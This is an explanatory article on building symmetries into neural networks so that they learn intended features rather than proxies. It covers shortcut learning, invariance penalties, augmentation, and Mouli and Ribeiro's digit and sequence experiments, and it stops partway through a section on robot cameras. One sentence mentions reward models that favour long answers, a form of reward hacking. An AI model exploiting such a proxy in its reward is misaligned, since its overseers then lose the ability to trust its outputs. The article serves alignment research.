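# Building symmetries into neural networks so that intended objectives are cheaper to learn than proxies

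## What a built-in symmetry does to the cost of a feature

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match the known correct answers, or labels, for a collection of examples. An equivariant neural network is built so that transforming the input in a particular way, such as rotating a picture or reordering a list, leaves the output the same or changes it in a matching way, whatever values the weights take. Engineers mostly build such networks because they can learn from fewer examples. But the built-in symmetry also changes which properties of the input a network can easily use, so it might help get a network to rely on the property its designer had in mind.

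The problem arises when two properties predict the label equally well in training. The intended feature is the one the designer wants the output to depend on. A proxy is another property that matches it on the training data but can differ from it later.

### Data that fit both features

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance and Invariance Inductive Bias for Learning from Insufficient Data*, imagine a training set in which every swan is white and the dogs come in many colours. A classifier that detects swans fits these photographs. A classifier that detects whiteness fits them almost as well, since only white dogs are a problem and it can handle them by giving the dog features more influence. Training compares classifiers by their loss, which measures how badly their outputs miss the labels, and these two have about the same loss. Adding more photographs of white swans would not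 change this.

Something other than the data then has to break the tie. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why networks tend to rely on whiteness. The early layers of an image network can already detect colour, while only later layers detect beaks and wings. The usual classification loss also provides little further training signal once a simple feature has made it small.

The bias toward features that are easier to learn can be very strong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues trained networks on images made by joining two pictures. One half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the other showed a car or a truck, and each half predicted the label perfectly. Every network's predictions depended entirely on the digit. Swapping the vehicle for another did not change the predictions, and the networks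 still relied on the digit when the researchers tried larger networks, regularization or ensembles.

A network can favor a proxy even when the proxy is the worse predictor. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, the more predictive feature matched the label 90 percent of the time and the less predictive one 85 percent, but the less predictive one had 64 times the amplitude in the input. Networks relied on the less predictive feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks than in shallow ones.

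How easily a network learns a feature depends partly on its architecture. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares this to speech, where people shorten words to save effort, but the anatomy of the mouth partly determines which sounds take effort. Designers choose the architecture, so they have some control over which features are easy to learn.

### Weight size, examples and training steps

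Researchers have not agreed on how to measure how easy a feature is to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing definitions of a simple feature, including that it has low frequency, that a linear readout can extract it before training, and that a short computer program can compute it. Three measurable kinds of difficulty matter most for symmetry.

One measure of how easy a feature is to learn is how large the weights must be for the output to depend on it. Weight size matters because many functions can fit the same data, and Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) note in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that in linear models with more weights than examples, gradient descent leads to the solution with the smallest weights. A feature with large numerical values is easy to learn by this measure because even a small weight on it has a large effect on the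 output.

Another cost is the number of examples a learner needs before the feature pays its way. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A model costs a fixed number of bits $C$ to describe, plus $D$ wasted bits for each of the $N$ labels it predicts imperfectly, and the idealized learner picks the model with the smallest total $C + ND$. Setting the totals for the two features equal gives the point at which the learner switches from the proxy to the intended feature:

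$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{intended}} - C_{\text{proxy}}}{D_{\text{proxy}} - D_{\text{intended}}}.$$

If the intended feature takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the proxy, but the proxy needs half a bit more per label, the network switches to the intended feature at 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested this idea on coloured digits, and trained networks moved between features in the predicted order. If the proxy never errs in training, the formula's denominator is zero and no amount of data causes the switch.

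Features also differ in how long they take to learn. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observed that networks trained on coloured digits pick up the colour quickly at the start and that the digit becomes dominant only later. Smaller batches, which make each training step noisier, reduced the reliance on colour.

These costs don't always rise and fall together. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports experiments on digit images with one extra pixel that reveals the label. Plain stochastic gradient descent learned the digit better than Muon, a newer training algorithm, when the pixel was dim, but worse when it was bright. This is apparently because gradient descent concentrates on whichever feature dominates, while Muon learns both at once. A claim that a design makes a feature "cheaper" is therefore unclear unless it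 specifies which cost.

### Groups, orbits and two kinds of symmetry

A photograph of a mug can be rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Any two of these rotations in a row are equivalent to one of the four, and each can be undone by one of the four. A set of transformations with these properties is called a group. The photograph's orbit is the set of all images that the group's transformations produce from it, in this case four pictures of the mug at different angles.

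A function is invariant if its output is the same across an orbit, so that $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every transformation $g$ in the group. A network that names the object should be invariant, because the correct output is "mug" for all four pictures. A function is equivariant if its output turns along with the input, so that $f(gx) = g\,f(x)$. A network that draws a box around the handle should be equivariant, because the handle moves. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same contrast with shifts, where sliding an object across the image should move the predicted box but not change the predicted class.

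The symmetry is a property of the relation between input and output, so "mug" is the right answer for a photograph of an upside-down mug even if the training set contains none. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021) stress this point in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* and credit equivariance with "ruling out a large class of meaningless shortcut features", such as the order in which the members of a set happen to be listed.

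### How designers enforce a symmetry

The oldest method is weight sharing. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so shifting the image shifts the response. Pooling the responses over all positions then gives an output that does not depend on the shift. Finzi and colleagues describe a general method for other symmetry groups. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and equivariance requires that transforming and then multiplying give the same result as multiplying and then transforming. This requirement is a set of linear equations in the entries of $W$. The designer solves them once, and training adjusts only the coefficients of the solutions. A stack of equivariant layers is also equivariant.

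Symmetrization leaves the network as it is and averages its outputs over the orbit:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(gx),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of transformations in the group. (For an equivariant output, one turns each answer back before averaging.) The result is exactly symmetric, at the price of one run per transformation. Quarter-turns need four runs. The reorderings of ten items need 3,628,800.

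It takes less compute to bring every input to a standard pose first, for instance by turning each photograph until its brightest edge is on top. All four pictures of the mug are then identical when they reach the network. But if an image has two equally bright edges, a tiny change to it can switch which edge ends up on top and abruptly change the output.

Designers can also build symmetries into transformers, the architecture behind current language models, by using the attention mask. Attention is the operation that lets each position in a text draw information from other positions, and the mask fixes which positions may draw on which. If a designer blocks the answer options of a multiple-choice question from drawing on one another and gives them all the same starting position number, reordering the options does not change what the network computes for each of them.

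Data augmentation instead keeps an ordinary network and adds transformed copies of the examples to the training set. It works with any architecture. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) describes it as replacing the loss on each example with an average over its transformed versions. The paper also finds a trade-off, because transformations that move the inputs only slightly regularize little, while those that move them far train the network on data unlike real data.

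For linear networks that separate two classes, data augmentation can have the same effect as a built-in symmetry. *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Chen and Zhu, 2023) proves that a symmetric network trained on the original data and an ordinary network trained on the augmented data converge to the same classifier, if the transformations preserve lengths and the augmentation uses every transformation in the group.

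Few people can afford the whole group, so what a partial sample achieves matters more in practice. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, answer this for a classical family of estimators. Let $r$ be the dimension of the space of functions under consideration, $r_{\text{inv}}$ the dimension of its invariant part, $n$ the number of examples and $|S|$ the number of randomly chosen transformations. The error is then of order

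$$\frac{r_{\text{inv}}}{n} + \frac{r}{n|S|}.$$

With $r = 1000$ and $r_{\text{inv}} = 100$, about ten random transformations bring the second term down to the size of the first, even if the group is infinite. Adding more hardly improves accuracy. But exact invariance requires averaging over every transformation in the group, if the group is finite and the space of functions is rich enough. This matters for proxies because a partly augmented model can score as well as an exactly invariant one and still depend slightly on the proxy, which might affect its output when the proxy takes an extreme value.

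### A worked example with two features

The smallest case that shows all this is a linear network with two inputs. Let $u$ be the intended feature and $v$ the proxy, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The network receives $(u, 3v)$ and outputs $w_1 u + 3 w_2 v$. In training, $u$, $v$ and the label always agree. The factor of 3 makes the proxy the stronger signal, and it plays much the same role as amplitude in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues.

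Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ fits the training data perfectly. Using the intended feature $u$ alone takes the weights $(1, 0)$, whose squared size is 1. Using the proxy $v$ alone takes $(0, 1/3)$, whose squared size is only $1/9$. The smallest weights that fit are a mixture, $(0.1, 0.3)$, in which the intended feature supplies 0.1 of the output and the proxy 0.9. If $v$ flips at test time while $u$ and the label stay at $+1$, the output is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, which has the wrong sign.

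Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively free of this bias. Their finding is consistent with the bias here because the two features in their data sometimes disagree, so a linear model can learn from the examples how much weight each deserves. Here the features never disagree, so only weight size determines how much the model relies on each.

Suppose the designer requires invariance to flipping $v$. The output must then be the same for $3v$ and $-3v$, which forces $w_2 = 0$, and fitting the data forces $w_1 = 1$. These weights give the right answer, $+1$, on the flipped test input. Their squared size is 1, up from 0.1, but no smaller weights satisfy both requirements. Full augmentation gives the same weights. A copy of an example with $v$ flipped and the label kept adds the equation $w_1 - 3w_2 = 1$, and only $(1, 0)$ satisfies both equations.

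A gentler option is to raise the proxy's price. Add a penalty $L$ on the squared proxy weight, so that training minimizes $w_1^2 + (1+L)\,w_2^2$ among the weights that fit. The intended feature's share of the output becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{9}{1+L}}.$$

At $L = 0$ the share is 0.1, as before. It passes one half when $L$ exceeds 8, which is also where the flipped input starts to get the right sign. At $L = 80$ it is 0.9, and it never quite reaches 1.

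| Treatment | Weights | Output when $v$ agrees | Output when $v$ flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | −0.8 |
| Penalty $L = 8$ | (0.5, 0.17) | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty $L = 80$ | (0.9, 0.03) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Invariance to flipping $v$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Symmetrization after training | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Equivariance to flipping $u$ and $v$ together | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | −0.8 |

The residual pathway priors of Finzi and colleagues apply this kind of penalty to whole networks. Each layer is the sum of a symmetric part and an unrestricted part, and training penalizes the unrestricted part more heavily. In the two-feature example, their scheme would set $L$ to the ratio of two variances, $\sigma_a^2/\sigma_b^2$, where a larger variance means a lighter penalty on that part. Their experiments on simulated pendulums and similar systems used variances of 100,000 and 1, which would make the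 intended feature supply 99.99 percent of the output. They correctly note that the model favours symmetric solutions whatever the two variances are, but this preference can be too weak for the intended feature to dominate. With equal variances, $L$ is 1 and the intended feature's share rises only from 0.1 to about 0.18.

The main weakness of a penalty is that the designer must know roughly how easy the proxy is to learn. If the input were $(u, 30v)$, the penalty would have to exceed 899 to do what 8 does here. A hard constraint that excludes $v$ works at any scale, but no evidence can overturn it. If $v$ turns out to matter for the label, only the penalized network can learn to use it, so the constraint is a disadvantage when the assumed symmetry is slightly wrong for the task.

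In the last row of the table, the group flips $u$ and $v$ together, and the output must change sign when they do. This is a true symmetry of the task, but every linear function of this kind already satisfies it, so it excludes nothing and the split stays at 0.1 to 0.9. A symmetry can separate two features only if they transform differently under it. Rotating the swan photographs would fail for the same reason, since a rotated white swan is still white and still a swan. Recolouring them would work, because it changes the colour but not whether the bird is a swan.

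The designer therefore has to know enough about the proxy in advance to name a transformation that changes it but not the intended feature. This is easy when the proxy is a bird's colour, but it is far from obvious what the transformation would be for an agent that learns the wrong goal.

### What averaging gains, and when it loses

For years, the case for symmetric networks rested on good results and upper bounds on error. Such bounds cannot show that an ordinary network does worse. In 2021, Elesedy and Zaidi calculated the gain exactly for the first time, for linear models. Any function splits into a symmetric part and a remainder that averages to zero over the group. If the task is symmetric and all inputs in an orbit are equally likely, symmetrizing the function lowers its expected squared error by exactly the average squared size of the remainder.

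The two-feature example follows this rule. Symmetrizing the weights $(0.1, 0.3)$ over flips of $v$ gives $(0.1, 0)$ and removes a remainder of $0.9v$, whose average square is 0.81. On test data where $v$ is a coin toss, the squared error falls by the same amount, from 1.62 to 0.81.

For least-squares regression on independent Gaussian inputs, with $n$ examples, $d$ input dimensions and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected gain when $n > d + 1$ is

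$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n - d - 1},$$

where $\dim A$ counts the independent directions that the averaging removes. Flipping one coordinate removes one direction. Shuffling all the coordinates removes $d - 1$, because only their sum survives. With $d = 10$, $n = 31$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the ordinary model has an error of 0.5 beyond the noise. Averaging over the flip saves 0.05 of it, and averaging over the shuffles saves 0.45.

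Outside linear models, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) showed in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* that, for a broad class of smooth functions, building in invariance to a finite group in effect multiplies the number of examples by the size of the group. Quarter turns form a group of four rotations, so a thousand photographs count as four thousand.

These results do not yet show that a built-in symmetry helps a network avoid a proxy. Elesedy and Zaidi's regression theorem assumes that the input coordinates are independent, so no coordinate can serve as a proxy for another. The gain comes from ignoring directions that contain only noise, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows. In the two-feature example, the damage persists because more examples of the same kind don't change the weights.

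Chen and Zhu raised a different objection, that Elesedy and Zaidi symmetrize a model after training, whereas people who use equivariant networks train with the symmetry in place. In the table, symmetrizing after training gives an output of 0.1 where the label is 1. The sign is right, but the output is too small because the model was never trained to make the intended feature supply what the proxy had contributed. On data like the training data, the symmetrized model has a squared error of 0.81, while the ordinary model had none.

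Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, turned this into a general result by dropping the assumption of symmetric inputs. Take two Gaussian features with correlation $\rho$, and a flip that reverses the second and spares the first, on which alone the label depends. With $n$ examples, their formulas give these expected errors beyond the noise:

- ordinary regression: $\dfrac{2\sigma^2}{n-3}$
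- symmetrization after training: $\dfrac{\sigma^2}{(n-3)(1-\rho^2)}$
- invariance during training: $\dfrac{\sigma^2}{n-2}$

Symmetrizing after training helps only when the correlation between the features is below about 0.71. At 0.99, it makes the error 25 times larger than that of ordinary regression, and the error grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Ordinary regression can't reliably divide weight between two nearly identical features. It may put too much on one and too little on the other, but these mistakes cancel as long as both features remain. Averaging removes one feature, so the mistake in the other's weight no longer cancels. Enforcing invariance during training avoids this problem and gives a lower error than ordinary regression at every correlation.

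That ranking holds when there are more examples than weights. When there are more weights than examples, which is closer to the case for modern networks, Lawrence and colleagues found that even enforcing invariance during training can raise the error, because the symmetry removes useful features that are correlated with the invariant ones. This is especially likely when the invariant features are strongly correlated with a few others. But they measured error on new data from the same source, where the correlations still hold. A designer who expects the proxy to stop tracking the objective would accept some of that extra error, just as they would to avoid a swan detector that relies on swans being white.

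## Digit and sequence classifiers that assume invariance until the data contradict it

A designer who can't say which transformation changes the proxy may still be able to list candidates. For pictures of digits, the list might include quarter turns, upside-down flips and swaps of the colour channels. *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (Mouli and Ribeiro, 2021) proposes that a network must be invariant to every listed transformation group unless the training data contradict that invariance. The invariance is required even if nothing in the data supports it. This is the most direct attempt to make dependence on a transformation hard to learn by default.

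Ordinary training does not assume invariance by default. Suppose the training data contain the sequence (A, B) with the label C, but never the sequence (B, A). However often (A, B) appears, the data don't determine the label of (B, A), so a trained network's answer depends on accidents of its architecture and training. Mouli and Ribeiro attribute the failure of networks on transformed inputs to this gap rather than to a lack of capacity. Other methods of the time filled the gap by comparing several environments and keeping the features that predict the label in all of them. Mouli and Ribeiro wanted a method that works with only one environment, so they use the list of groups in place of the information a second environment would have provided.

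Forcing every listed invariance on the network is the opposite mistake. A 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a network that is invariant to half-turns can hardly tell them apart. Data augmentation has the same problem, because it adds upside-down 6s that look like 9s but are labelled 6. The conflict is visible even if every training digit is upright, because turning one real example produces something very like another with a different label. Mouli and Ribeiro's rule depends on such conflicts.

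Lawrence and colleagues describe 6 and 9 as distinct digits that look similar, so their usual orientation is useful information that a rotation-invariant network discards. They cite a 2018 experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which rotational equivariance improved accuracy on handwritten digits only when the experimenters had artificially rotated them.

### Sorting the weights by invariance

The method works on the weights of individual neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Write each transformation in a group as a matrix $T$ and average them all:

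$$\bar T = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{T \in G} T.$$

Mathematicians call this average the Reynolds operator. Unlike symmetrization, this calculation happens only once, before training. A neuron with weights $w$ is invariant to the group exactly when the averaging leaves its weights unchanged ($w^\top \bar T = w^\top$). Such weights form a subspace, which can be found with standard linear algebra.

Mouli and Ribeiro work through the example of an image filter with 27 weights, covering three by three pixels in three colour channels. Invariance to quarter turns requires each channel's four corner weights to equal one another, and likewise its four edge weights, but leaves the centre weight free. Each channel then has three free weights, for a total of nine. Invariance to colour swaps requires the three channels to share their weights, which also leaves nine free. Requiring both invariances leaves three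 free weights. Removing the overlaps so that no direction is counted twice divides the 27 dimensions into four subspaces.

| Weights invariant to | Dimensions | Penalty for using one such subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Turns and colour swaps | 3 | 1 |
| Turns only | 6 | 2 |
| Colour swaps only | 6 | 2 |
| Neither | 12 | 4 |

The neuron learns one coefficient for each of the 27 dimensions, so it has as many parameters as an ordinary neuron and can compute the same functions. The two differ only in how easily they learn each function.

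The penalty depends on the least invariant subspace that any neuron uses. It equals the number of subspaces with more invariances than that one, used or not, plus the number of used subspaces with equally many. For example, a filter that uses both the turns-only and the colour-only weights has a penalty of 3. Training minimizes the usual loss plus this penalty multiplied by a strength $\lambda$.

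Unlike a penalty on weight size, this count works even if the designer doesn't know roughly how strong the proxy is. It depends only on whether the weights are zero, so it penalizes a proxy with a large amplitude as much as a faint one. But gradient descent can't minimize a count, because a count changes in jumps. Mouli and Ribeiro therefore train with a smooth approximation, in which a subspace with squared weight size $z$ counts as $\tau z/(\tau z + 1)$ instead of 1, for some constant $\tau \geq 1$. In the two-feature example, the intended feature alone needed weights of squared size 1 and the proxy alone needed $1/9$. With $\tau = 1$ these count as 0.5 and 0.1, so the proxy again gets a much smaller penalty. With $\tau = 100$ they count as 0.99 and 0.92, so the penalties are nearly equal.

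The designer still has to choose $\lambda$. Mouli and Ribeiro try several values, measure each network's accuracy on validation examples held back from training, and pick the largest $\lambda$ whose accuracy is within 5 percent of the best.

### Sliding a rod before turning it

The designer wants counterfactual invariance, which is stronger than ordinary invariance. A network is counterfactually invariant if its output would have been the same had the process that produced the input used a different irrelevant transformation, with everything else unchanged. Ordinary invariance only covers transformations of the finished input, and the two can differ if another transformation is applied after the irrelevant one.

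Mouli and Ribeiro use a picture of a rod to show that a network can be invariant to sideways slides and still fail when a slide is followed by a rotation. The task is to report whether the rod is upright or flat, regardless of its sideways position. Suppose a network adds up the middle row of pixels. An upright rod crosses that row in one place and gives a small sum, while a flat rod lies along it and gives a large one. Sliding the finished picture sideways never changes the sum, because pixels that leave one edge come back at the other. But sliding the upright rod five pixels sideways and then turning the picture by 90 degrees leaves the rod flat and five rows from the middle. The middle row is now empty, so the network's output is wrong.

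The same thing happened in an experiment with 60-by-60-pixel images. A network strictly invariant to horizontal shifts learned to predict how far an image had been rotated, with 100 percent accuracy in training. Its accuracy was 75 percent on images that Mouli and Ribeiro had shifted by 20 pixels before rotating them.

Invariance and counterfactual invariance coincide if the irrelevant transformations form a normal subgroup. This means that for every irrelevant transformation $h$ and every transformation $g$ in the combined group, $g h g^{-1}$ is also irrelevant. An irrelevant change made before a relevant one must therefore be equivalent to some irrelevant change made after it. Colour swaps and turns meet this condition because their order makes no difference. Sideways slides don't, because a sideways slide before a quarter turn is equivalent to a vertical slide after it. Adding vertical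 slides to the irrelevant group would solve the problem for the rod. Mouli and Ribeiro chose all their main tasks to satisfy the condition, so their results don't show how well the method works without it.

Text has no obvious group of transformations, so researchers often write the counterfactual examples by hand. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, show how this can fall short. In their example, a network judges whether a product review is helpful, and its answer shouldn't depend on whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and the rest are sarcastic. A positive tone usually means that the reviewer liked the product, but sarcastic reviewers write in a positive tone when they disliked it and a neutral tone when they liked it. An annotator asked to rewrite a positive review with the opposite opinion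 will probably assume that the reviewer was sincere and write a negative one. Training on such pairs teaches the network to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but it can still treat neutral ones differently. The remedy is to have annotators consider every likely context, not just the most likely one.

Researchers have since applied the same definition to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and can favour long ones. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) requires that an answer would have received the same score if its length had been different.

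### Accuracy on twelve tasks

Eight of Mouli and Ribeiro's twelve tasks use handwritten digits in red. Four use only 3s and 4s, which can't be rotated into each other, and four use all ten digits. The tasks differ in how many of the three listed transformations are relevant, from none to all, and in which ones. The network must report any relevant transformations along with the digit, so if colour is relevant, it must name both the digit and its colour. The training images vary only in the relevant ways, while the test images vary in every listed way.

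The other four tasks use sequences of ten integers between 1 and 99. The network has to compute the sum of all ten, the sum of all but the first, the sum of the numbers in even positions minus the sum of those in odd positions, or the length of the opening run of numbers that are at least 20. Only the last depends on the complete order. For the three sums, every training sequence is sorted, and the test sequences are rearranged in ways that don't change the answer.

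The table gives test accuracy in percent. The ordinary network is a convolutional network for images and a transformer for sequences. For sequences, the forced-invariant column gives the best result from three networks that are invariant to all reorderings.

| Data | Irrelevant transformations | Ordinary | Forced invariant | Penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s and 4s | None | 96.1 | 16.0 | 94.5 |
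| 3s and 4s | Colour | 15.1 | 50.1 | 94.2 |
| 3s and 4s | Turns and flips | 54.9 | 32.1 | 95.8 |
| 3s and 4s | All three | 49.5 | 97.2 | 94.9 |
| All digits | None | 89.4 | 15.6 | 90.9 |
| All digits | Colour | 4.5 | 47.6 | 88.7 |
| All digits | Turns and flips | 25.9 | 44.4 | 62.7 |
| All digits | All three | 11.3 | 68.5 | 65.0 |
| Sequences | None | 100.0 | 23.4 | 95.7 |
| Sequences | Swaps within odd and within even positions | 0.9 | 1.0 | 71.9 |
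| Sequences | Swaps among positions 2 to 10 | 12.2 | 10.7 | 42.1 |
| Sequences | All swaps | 20.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The ordinary networks do very well when every listed transformation is relevant and badly otherwise. With all three groups irrelevant, the ordinary network scores 49.5 percent on 3s and 4s, no better than guessing. The forced-invariant networks do badly when a transformation is relevant. When colour is relevant but turns and flips are not, they score 32 percent, about what they would get by reading the digit correctly and guessing among three colours. Only the penalized network works across the whole range of cases.

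The penalty itself seems to be responsible, since the same architecture fails without it. On a task with 3s and 4s where colour was irrelevant, a penalty strength of 0.1 raised test accuracy from 15.7 to 96.3 percent and lowered validation accuracy by less than one point. The network was trained only on red digits, which it could fit with or without the penalty.

Results on the full set of digits are much weaker when turns and flips are irrelevant. This is partly because the test keeps the original label after turning an image, which is unfair to any network, since an upside-down 9 still counts as a 9 even though it looks like a 6. But the rule for choosing $\lambda$ matters too. The upright 6s and 9s in the training data are evidence against invariance to turns, but with all three groups irrelevant, the strongest penalty lowered validation accuracy only from 99.2 to 97.8 percent. That drop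 is within the 5 percent allowance, so the method accepted the penalty. In practice, the method assumes invariance unless doing so lowers accuracy by more than 5 percent, so it can miss a contradiction that affects only a few examples.

The allowance did more harm in the task of summing all numbers but the first. The rule chose $\lambda = 10$, which gave 42 percent accuracy on the test. Without any penalty, the same architecture averaged 80 percent, though results varied enormously between runs. Validation accuracy was at least 98 percent in both cases, because the validation sequences are sorted like the training sequences and don't test what happens when the order changes. They can show that a penalty is too strong to fit the data, but they are almost useless for choosing the best of the weaker penalties.

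The method can also miss some symmetries in sequences. It stops constructing subspaces once they cover all possible weights. For five numbers this happens after five subspaces, although the ten possible swaps can combine into 1,024 subsets. The penalty can therefore be the same whether or not a neuron gives positions 2 and 4 equal weight. Subtracting the odd positions from the even ones requires this kind of equality, which may be one reason accuracy on that task stopped at 72 percent.

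### When missing variation protects a proxy

Mouli and Ribeiro's approach assumes that the curators of a dataset varied only what matters for the task. On this assumption, photographs of animals are mostly upright because nobody needed upside-down ones to show what a cat is. The lack of variation in orientation can then be "counted as evidence against its effect on the image labels". The experiments can't test this assumption, because Mouli and Ribeiro generated the training data to satisfy it.

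The rule of assuming invariance until the data contradict it can fail when nobody thought to collect examples of a variation that matters. For example, a network might judge from photographs whether parcels are safely packed, in a warehouse where staff always stand them upright. The unsafe parcels in the training set all have dented boxes. If upside-down flips are among the candidate symmetries, the rule makes the network invariant to them, and it will approve an undented parcel that is upside down. Dents were a proxy for unsafe packing, and the rule has removed orientation, another cue the network could have used.

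The rule can also make a network rely on a proxy when the intended feature does vary. In the two-feature example, the rule removes the proxy $v$ if the designer lists only flips of $v$. But if the designer lists only flips of the intended feature $u$, invariance to these doesn't conflict with the data, because $v$ predicts every label. The network then relies entirely on the proxy, whereas under ordinary training the intended feature supplied a tenth of the output. Similarly, in a town where all left arrows are blue and all right arrows are red, a classifier of arrow signs would learn the colours if the designer listed mirror flips but not colour changes.

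Listing both flips doesn't solve this. The network has to use at least one of the features to fit the labels, and the exact count is 1 for either feature alone and 2 for both. The penalty therefore discourages mixing the features but doesn't favour the intended one. The smooth version favours the proxy because the proxy needs smaller weights. The designer still has to judge which transformations should not matter.

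Lawrence and colleagues provide two measurements that can help with this judgment. One is the accuracy of a small classifier trained to tell original examples from randomly transformed copies. If it can't beat 50 percent, the data already vary evenly over the group. When the transformations are quarter turns and the pictures are all upright, the classifier can reach at most 87.5 percent, because a quarter of the random turns leave the picture unchanged. ModelNet40, a standard collection of three-dimensional shapes, has strongly preferred orientations.

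The other measurement is how well an example's orientation alone predicts its label. If orientation predicts the label well, as with the 6 and the 9, augmentation will probably discard useful information. This measurement would reveal some false invariances, but it can't distinguish useful information from a proxy. If every photograph of a faulty machine part happened to be upside down, orientation would predict the label very well, and a designer relying on the measurement would keep it.

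Mouli and Ribeiro impose invariance when the training data are all upright, but some later methods may relax it in that case. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues, 2026) adds unrestricted parts to each equivariant layer, as residual pathway priors do, but adjusts their influence during training. A small learned function scores each pair of layer input and correct output, and the method subtracts the average score of transformed copies of that pair. If the data are symmetric, these differences average to zero and the unrestricted parts fade. If the data are all upright, the average need not be zero, and the layer may go on using orientation.

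On ModelNet40, a strictly symmetric network classified 68 percent of the shapes correctly, whether they were aligned or randomly rotated. The adjustable network reached 80 percent on rotated shapes and 90 percent on aligned ones. The gain on rotated shapes suggests that strict constraints can make a network harder to train even when the symmetry holds. The further ten points on aligned shapes presumably come from using their orientation, which helps if shapes will always be aligned. Otherwise, the network has learned a proxy.

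### Learning which symmetries to keep

A year after the digit experiments, Mouli and Ribeiro (2022), in *Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-Invariant Classification in OOD Tasks*, searched for the simplest causal model that connects the labels to the transformations associated with label changes. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) The classifier breaks only the symmetries that this model requires it to break. The transformations can now come from any known equivalence relation, which is a rule for when two inputs count as the same in some respect, rather than only from a list of matrix groups. Under conditions that guarantee the data can identify the right model, the classifier does equally well on training-like and transformed data.

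They tried this on two physics tasks. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes one with a pendulum, in which the method finds that the prediction should not depend on the initial potential energy. The survey also notes that someone must still specify which transformations to consider. Searching for the simplest model doesn't solve the proxy problem, because a model that links the label to a proxy can be as simple as one that links it to the intended feature.

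More recent work tries to do without a predefined list of symmetries. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) notes that most methods for building symmetric networks still assume that the designer knows the group. *Learning Equivariant Models by Discovering Symmetries with Learnable Augmentations* (2025) learns which transformations to use for data augmentation, and the designer can inspect the result and decide how strongly to enforce it. Ordinary networks trained this way performed about as well as networks designed with the true symmetry. *Self-Supervised Detection of Perfect and Partial Input-Dependent Symmetries* (2023) estimates the level of symmetry of each input separately, without labels. This could suit digits, because a 4 can be rotated much further than a 6 before it resembles something else.

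These methods need some trace of the symmetry in the data, which economical data lack. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) distinguishes discovering an unknown symmetry from testing for a given one. Mouli and Ribeiro's rule differs from both because it assumes a given symmetry without positive evidence and drops it only if it fits the data badly.

An ordinary network may not learn a symmetry by itself, even with plenty of varied data. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) includes a test in which a network receives a list of numbers and must decide whether their median, spread and range all exceed certain thresholds, so the order of the list is irrelevant. With lists of 8 numbers and 100,000 examples, an ordinary network reached 96.8 percent accuracy and an invariant one reached 99.5 percent. With lists of 32 numbers,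 the ordinary network reached only 81.0 percent, while the invariant one reached 97.8 percent after just 1,000 examples. The ordinary network's outputs still changed noticeably when the researchers shuffled the list.

Other networks do learn some symmetries from data. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes an earlier particle-physics experiment in which a transformer became invariant to rotations in a plane but not to a much larger group of linear transformations, and reports similar findings of its own. Even in physics, the right amount of symmetry isn't always obvious. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) notes that particle collisions obey the symmetries of special relativity exactly, but the recorded data do not, because detectors have blind spots and distort what they measure. It recommends a mild penalty on violations in such cases, since a strict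 constraint would rule out corrections that the data require.

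## Robot arms seen from an angle, where the built-in symmetry is slightly wrong

If someone turns a tableful of blocks by 90 degrees, a robot arm that picks them up should make the same movements as before, turned by 90 degrees. This symmetry is easy to build in when the camera looks straight down. Turning the blocks then turns the picture by the same amount, so a rotation-equivariant image network has exactly the right symmetry. But many cameras look at the table from one side, and then turning the blocks changes the picture in a way that rotating the picture doesn't reproduce.

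Suppose a camera looks down at 30 degrees to the table, and a 10-centimetre stick lies from left to right across its view. Ignoring perspective, the stick is 10 units wide in the picture. If the stick is turned to point away from the camera, it is only 5 units tall in the picture, because the tilt halves lengths in that direction. If the picture is rotated by 90 degrees instead, the stick is 10 units tall. The table's edge also runs up the side of the picture, and objects standing on the table appear to lie on their sides, so no arrangement of objects would give the camera this picture.

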